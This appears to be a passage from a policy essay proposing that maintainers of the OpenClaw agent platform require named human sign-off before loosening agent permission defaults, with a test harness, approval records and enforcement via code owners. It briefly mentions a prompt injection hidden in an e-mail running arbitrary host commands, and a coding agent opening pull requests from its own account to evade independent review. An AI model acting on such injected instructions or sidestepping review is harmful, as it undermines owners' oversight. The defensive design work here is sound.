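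Waiting for sign-off on a looser default does little harm, and the wait should be short. OpenClaw's security maintainers post the start and end of their shifts in a shared channel, so someone who can approve a change may often be available the same day.

Sign-off could also make people think the defaults are safer than they are. The procedure applies only to changes, so it misses a default that was permissive from the beginning. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and a rule about expansions would never require anyone to justify that. Projects should describe the approval as a check on changes and review their existing defaults separately.

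### A rule precise enough to test

The following rule is a proposal. Parts of it resemble existing practice, but OpenClaw has not adopted it, and neither have the older projects:

*If a change lets an agent or an outsider do more, or do it with fewer checks, on any installation whose owner has not chosen this, a named person who neither wrote nor requested the change must approve a written record of it before release.*

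| Part | Proposed requirement | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Settings covered | All settings except those marked harmless, wherever the value comes from | OpenClaw's listing of its configuration schema |
| What counts | Any tested action that meets fewer checks than in the last stable release | Kubernetes' question about changed default behaviour |
| Approver | One person from a named group, independent of the change | Kubernetes' readiness reviewers |
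| Record | One page, kept in the repository | Fedora's change pages |
| Notice | Shown before the upgrade, with the setting that keeps the old behaviour | OpenClaw's upgrade note for version 2026.9.2 |
| Emergency | One maintainer may restore an earlier value; a second signs within three days | OpenClaw's direct route for security fixes |
| Review | After 90 days | NIST's advice to reconsider exceptions periodically |

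People will disagree about what counts as an expansion unless they can test it. One way is to replace the model with a script that always requests the same action, then record how the agent program responds:

- 0: the program refuses.
- 1: a person decides.
- 2: an automated reviewer decides.
- 3: the action goes ahead.

A change is an expansion if it raises the number for at least one action in at least one configuration. In symbols, r_new(c, a) > r_old(c, a) for some pair, where r(c, a) is the number for action a in configuration c. Lower numbers elsewhere don't cancel this out, because the benefits and losses may fall on different owners.

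Take the command that deletes old log files, and assume that `find` is not on the owner's list of permitted programs. The April change would have given these results:

| Configuration | Before 2026.4.2 | 2026.4.2 | Expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `coding` profile, command policy blank | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| `messaging` profile, command policy blank | 0 | 0 | No |
| `coding` profile, owner has required prompts | 1 | 1 | No |

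The first row is enough to require sign-off. The test needs a separate run for each named profile, mode and installation method because a loose default can hide the effect of later changes. An agent that may already run any command scores 3 on almost everything, so a new tool for reading files would not raise its score, though it would raise the score of an agent with the `messaging` profile.

The list of actions should include running a program on the host, changing a file outside the workspace, contacting a new website, sending a message, using a password, reading another person's conversation and changing the agent's own settings, as well as an outsider's attempt to connect. This list could go out of date, as the one in OpenClaw's configuration guard did. To prevent that, the build could fail whenever a developer adds a tool that no test uses.

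OpenClaw could add these tests to its release checks, which already cover nine combinations of installing and upgrading the Gateway on Linux, Windows and macOS. Actions that go to an automated reviewer are harder to test, because the reviewer is a language model and may answer differently each time. A test can record that an action goes to the reviewer, but only repeated runs would show that the reviewer had become more lenient.

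Some cases would still need judgement. If a project removes a prompt and runs the same command in a sandbox instead, the score rises from 1 to 3, so the change needs sign-off, but the approver can accept the sandbox as a good reason. A bug fix is exempt if it only makes the program do what the documentation for the last stable release already promised. If maintainers can't agree whether the exemption applies, they should treat the change as an expansion, because writing the page takes about an hour and the argument could easily take longer.

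### Who signs, and what they sign

The approver must be a person. OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow* already treats a positive result from ClawSweeper as "supporting evidence, not maintainer approval", and OpenClaw's *Review And Validation* tells maintainers not to leave their judgement to it. If a coding agent wrote the change, the person who gave it the task counts as the author. Otherwise that person could have the agent open a pull request from its own account, then approve the change as if a colleague had written it.

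For the April change, the record might have looked like this:

- **Change:** a blank command policy means `full` instead of `allowlist`, and approval prompts are off.
- **Affected:** new owners, and existing owners who left these settings blank.
- **Worst new result:** an instruction hidden in an e-mail can run any program with the owner's rights, and nobody sees a prompt.
- **To keep the old behaviour:** set the policy to `allowlist` and prompts to `on-miss`.
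- **Also affected:** invalid entries in the approvals record, and Claude Code when OpenClaw starts it.
- **Reason:** in a maintainer's own words.
- **Names and dates:** author, approver, and a review 90 days after the stable release.

The "also affected" line needs the most thought, because tests of ordinary settings may not reveal those effects. An approver who asked what else depended on the setting might have found both April effects.

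Notice to users should come from the same page, so that nobody has to write it twice. Under OpenClaw's guidelines in March, contributors were supposed to add each new release note at the end of "Changes" or "Fixes". This may explain why the end of approval prompts appeared partway down the list, since entries were ordered by when they were added rather than by importance. The rule in OpenClaw's handbook, to order entries by their effect on users, is better. An expansion of an agent's powers should still have its own place at the top, and the updater should show it before installing the release.

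GitHub can enforce the sign-off when someone merges a change. A script could write the test results to one file, say `/security/defaults.json`, and the code owners file could assign that results file to the security group. Any change that altered a result would then have to alter the results file too, even if the cause was in the setup program or the Docker file.

A code owners file is easy to get wrong. GitHub uses the last line that matches a path, so a later line that gave `*.json` to a tools team would override the security group's ownership of a JSON configuration file. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax. It recommends giving the code owners file itself an owner, because otherwise someone could remove the protection in one pull request and change the default in the next.

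A maintainer who can push directly to the main branch can bypass these rules, so the publishing job should run the same comparison on the finished packages and stop if it finds an expansion without a signed record. This check would fit well in OpenClaw's separate approval step for publication. For an urgent security fix, the approver could sign a private record, and the maintainers could publish the record once users had the update.

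The emergency exception applies when a stricter default has just broken people's installations. One maintainer could immediately restore any value from the last stable release before the restriction, or set a stricter one. If nobody else signed off within three days, the next release would have to remove that maintainer's change. Ordinary restrictions don't need this exception, so a maintainer can always tighten a dangerous default without waiting for a signature.

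After 90 days, the approver and one other maintainer should review complaints, reported attacks and any new safeguards. For example, OpenClaw announced its `auto` mode after the April change, and a scheduled review would have required the maintainers to compare the two. The project shouldn't loosen the same setting again while a review is overdue.

### March and April under this rule

| Change | Needs sign-off? | Likely effect of the rule |
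|---|---|---|
| New agents get `messaging` (2026.3.2) | No | None; the complaints would still have come |
| Messages can go to outside coding agents (2026.3.2) | Yes | A written reason and a named approver; the notes already called it breaking |
| New agents get `coding` (2026.3.7) | Yes | Little or no delay, because the emergency exception applies |
| Host commands run without prompts (2026.4.2) | Yes | A prominent warning, a reason, and a chance to stop or narrow it |
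| Local programs can gain a new role silently (2026.4.2) | Probably | A decision on whether it only restored documented behaviour |
| Invalid approval values use the default (2026.4.2) | Only if a test includes one | The approver might notice the link with the host command change |

A sign-off rule would not have prevented March's chat-only agents, because a restriction caused them. The repair would have gone through quickly, since `coding` gave agents fewer tools than they had before version 2026.3.2.

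Sign-off would most likely have brought a modest benefit for the April change. The maintainers would probably still have wanted agents to run commands without prompts, and an approver who shared OpenClaw's trust model might well have agreed. But the approver could have asked why the new default had to apply to existing owners too. Limiting the change to new installations would have kept prompts on every upgraded machine whose owner hadn't chosen a setting, with no loss to new users.

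### How often would maintainers have to sign?

The release notes for versions 2026.3.2 and 2026.3.7 each contain one known entry that would need sign-off. Version 2026.4.2 has two, plus the arguable entry on invalid values. Of those two, only one is among the fifteen entries under "Changes"; the other, the silent role change, is under "Fixes". These releases are not consecutive and stand out because their defaults changed, so most releases would probably need fewer signatures. A project that wants a reliable figure should run the comparison on every release for a month before making the rule compulsory.

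Between March and November 2026, OpenClaw made at least nine changes that appear to expand agents' powers. Four are the changes in the table above that need sign-off or probably do. The others let agents read each other's conversations, change the default model, send messages between chat services and, if they have full access, apply configuration changes without a prompt. They also gave the automated reviewer authority over medium-risk commands.

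| Expansions a month | Writing the page (one hour each) | Approving it (30 minutes each) | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the known rate) | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 4 (if most are still unknown) | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |

Even the higher figure is about as much time as OpenClaw spent on security reports in one day last spring, assuming 30 minutes per report. It excludes building the tests and sorting out false alarms, which would take most of the time in the first month or two. It also holds only if the tests ignore new tools that don't expand an agent's powers. If every new feature needed a signature, approvers would soon stop reading the pages.

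### Could the owner decide instead?

Asking each owner at upgrade is better in principle, because the person who bears the risk makes the choice. At OpenClaw's known rate of such changes, an owner would get about one question a month, which is tolerable. But reaching the owner is difficult, because many upgrades are automatic and even OpenClaw's limited profiles let an agent start an update itself. The question must go to a person through a channel where the agent can't answer for them, and the old value should stay in force until they reply. Owners who never reply would keep their old settings indefinitely, so the project would have to support both behaviours.

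Applying a looser default only to new installs is simpler than requiring sign-off and probably protects more people, because a careless approval can't affect machines that are already running. If a project could adopt only one measure, this would be the better choice. It doesn't protect new owners, though, and an existing owner who moves to another computer and runs setup again could lose a protection without realising it. OpenClaw's extended-stable releases, which are maintained for longer than ordinary ones, give owners a little more time to prepare, but the project retires each release line after about a month.

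A project could also have no default and make every new owner choose between named profiles, much as LangChain makes programmers explicitly accept dangerous code. This suits interactive setup. Automated installations still need a value, so the script's author would choose for everyone who used it, as already happens with E2B's quick-start script. A profile can also keep its name while its permissions change, as OpenClaw's `auto` mode did when its reviewer gained wider authority, so sign-off would still be useful for those changes.

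Time-limited trials are the least convincing alternative if the project starts them without asking. An agent that runs commands freely can do serious damage on the first day, and two weeks without an incident reveals little about the risk of rare attacks. When the trial ends, jobs the owner has come to rely on may start waiting for approval. A trial makes more sense as an offer. The updater could let an owner work without prompts in a sandbox for a week, then list the commands that would have needed approval. The owner could use that list to write a narrower allowlist and might not need the looser default.
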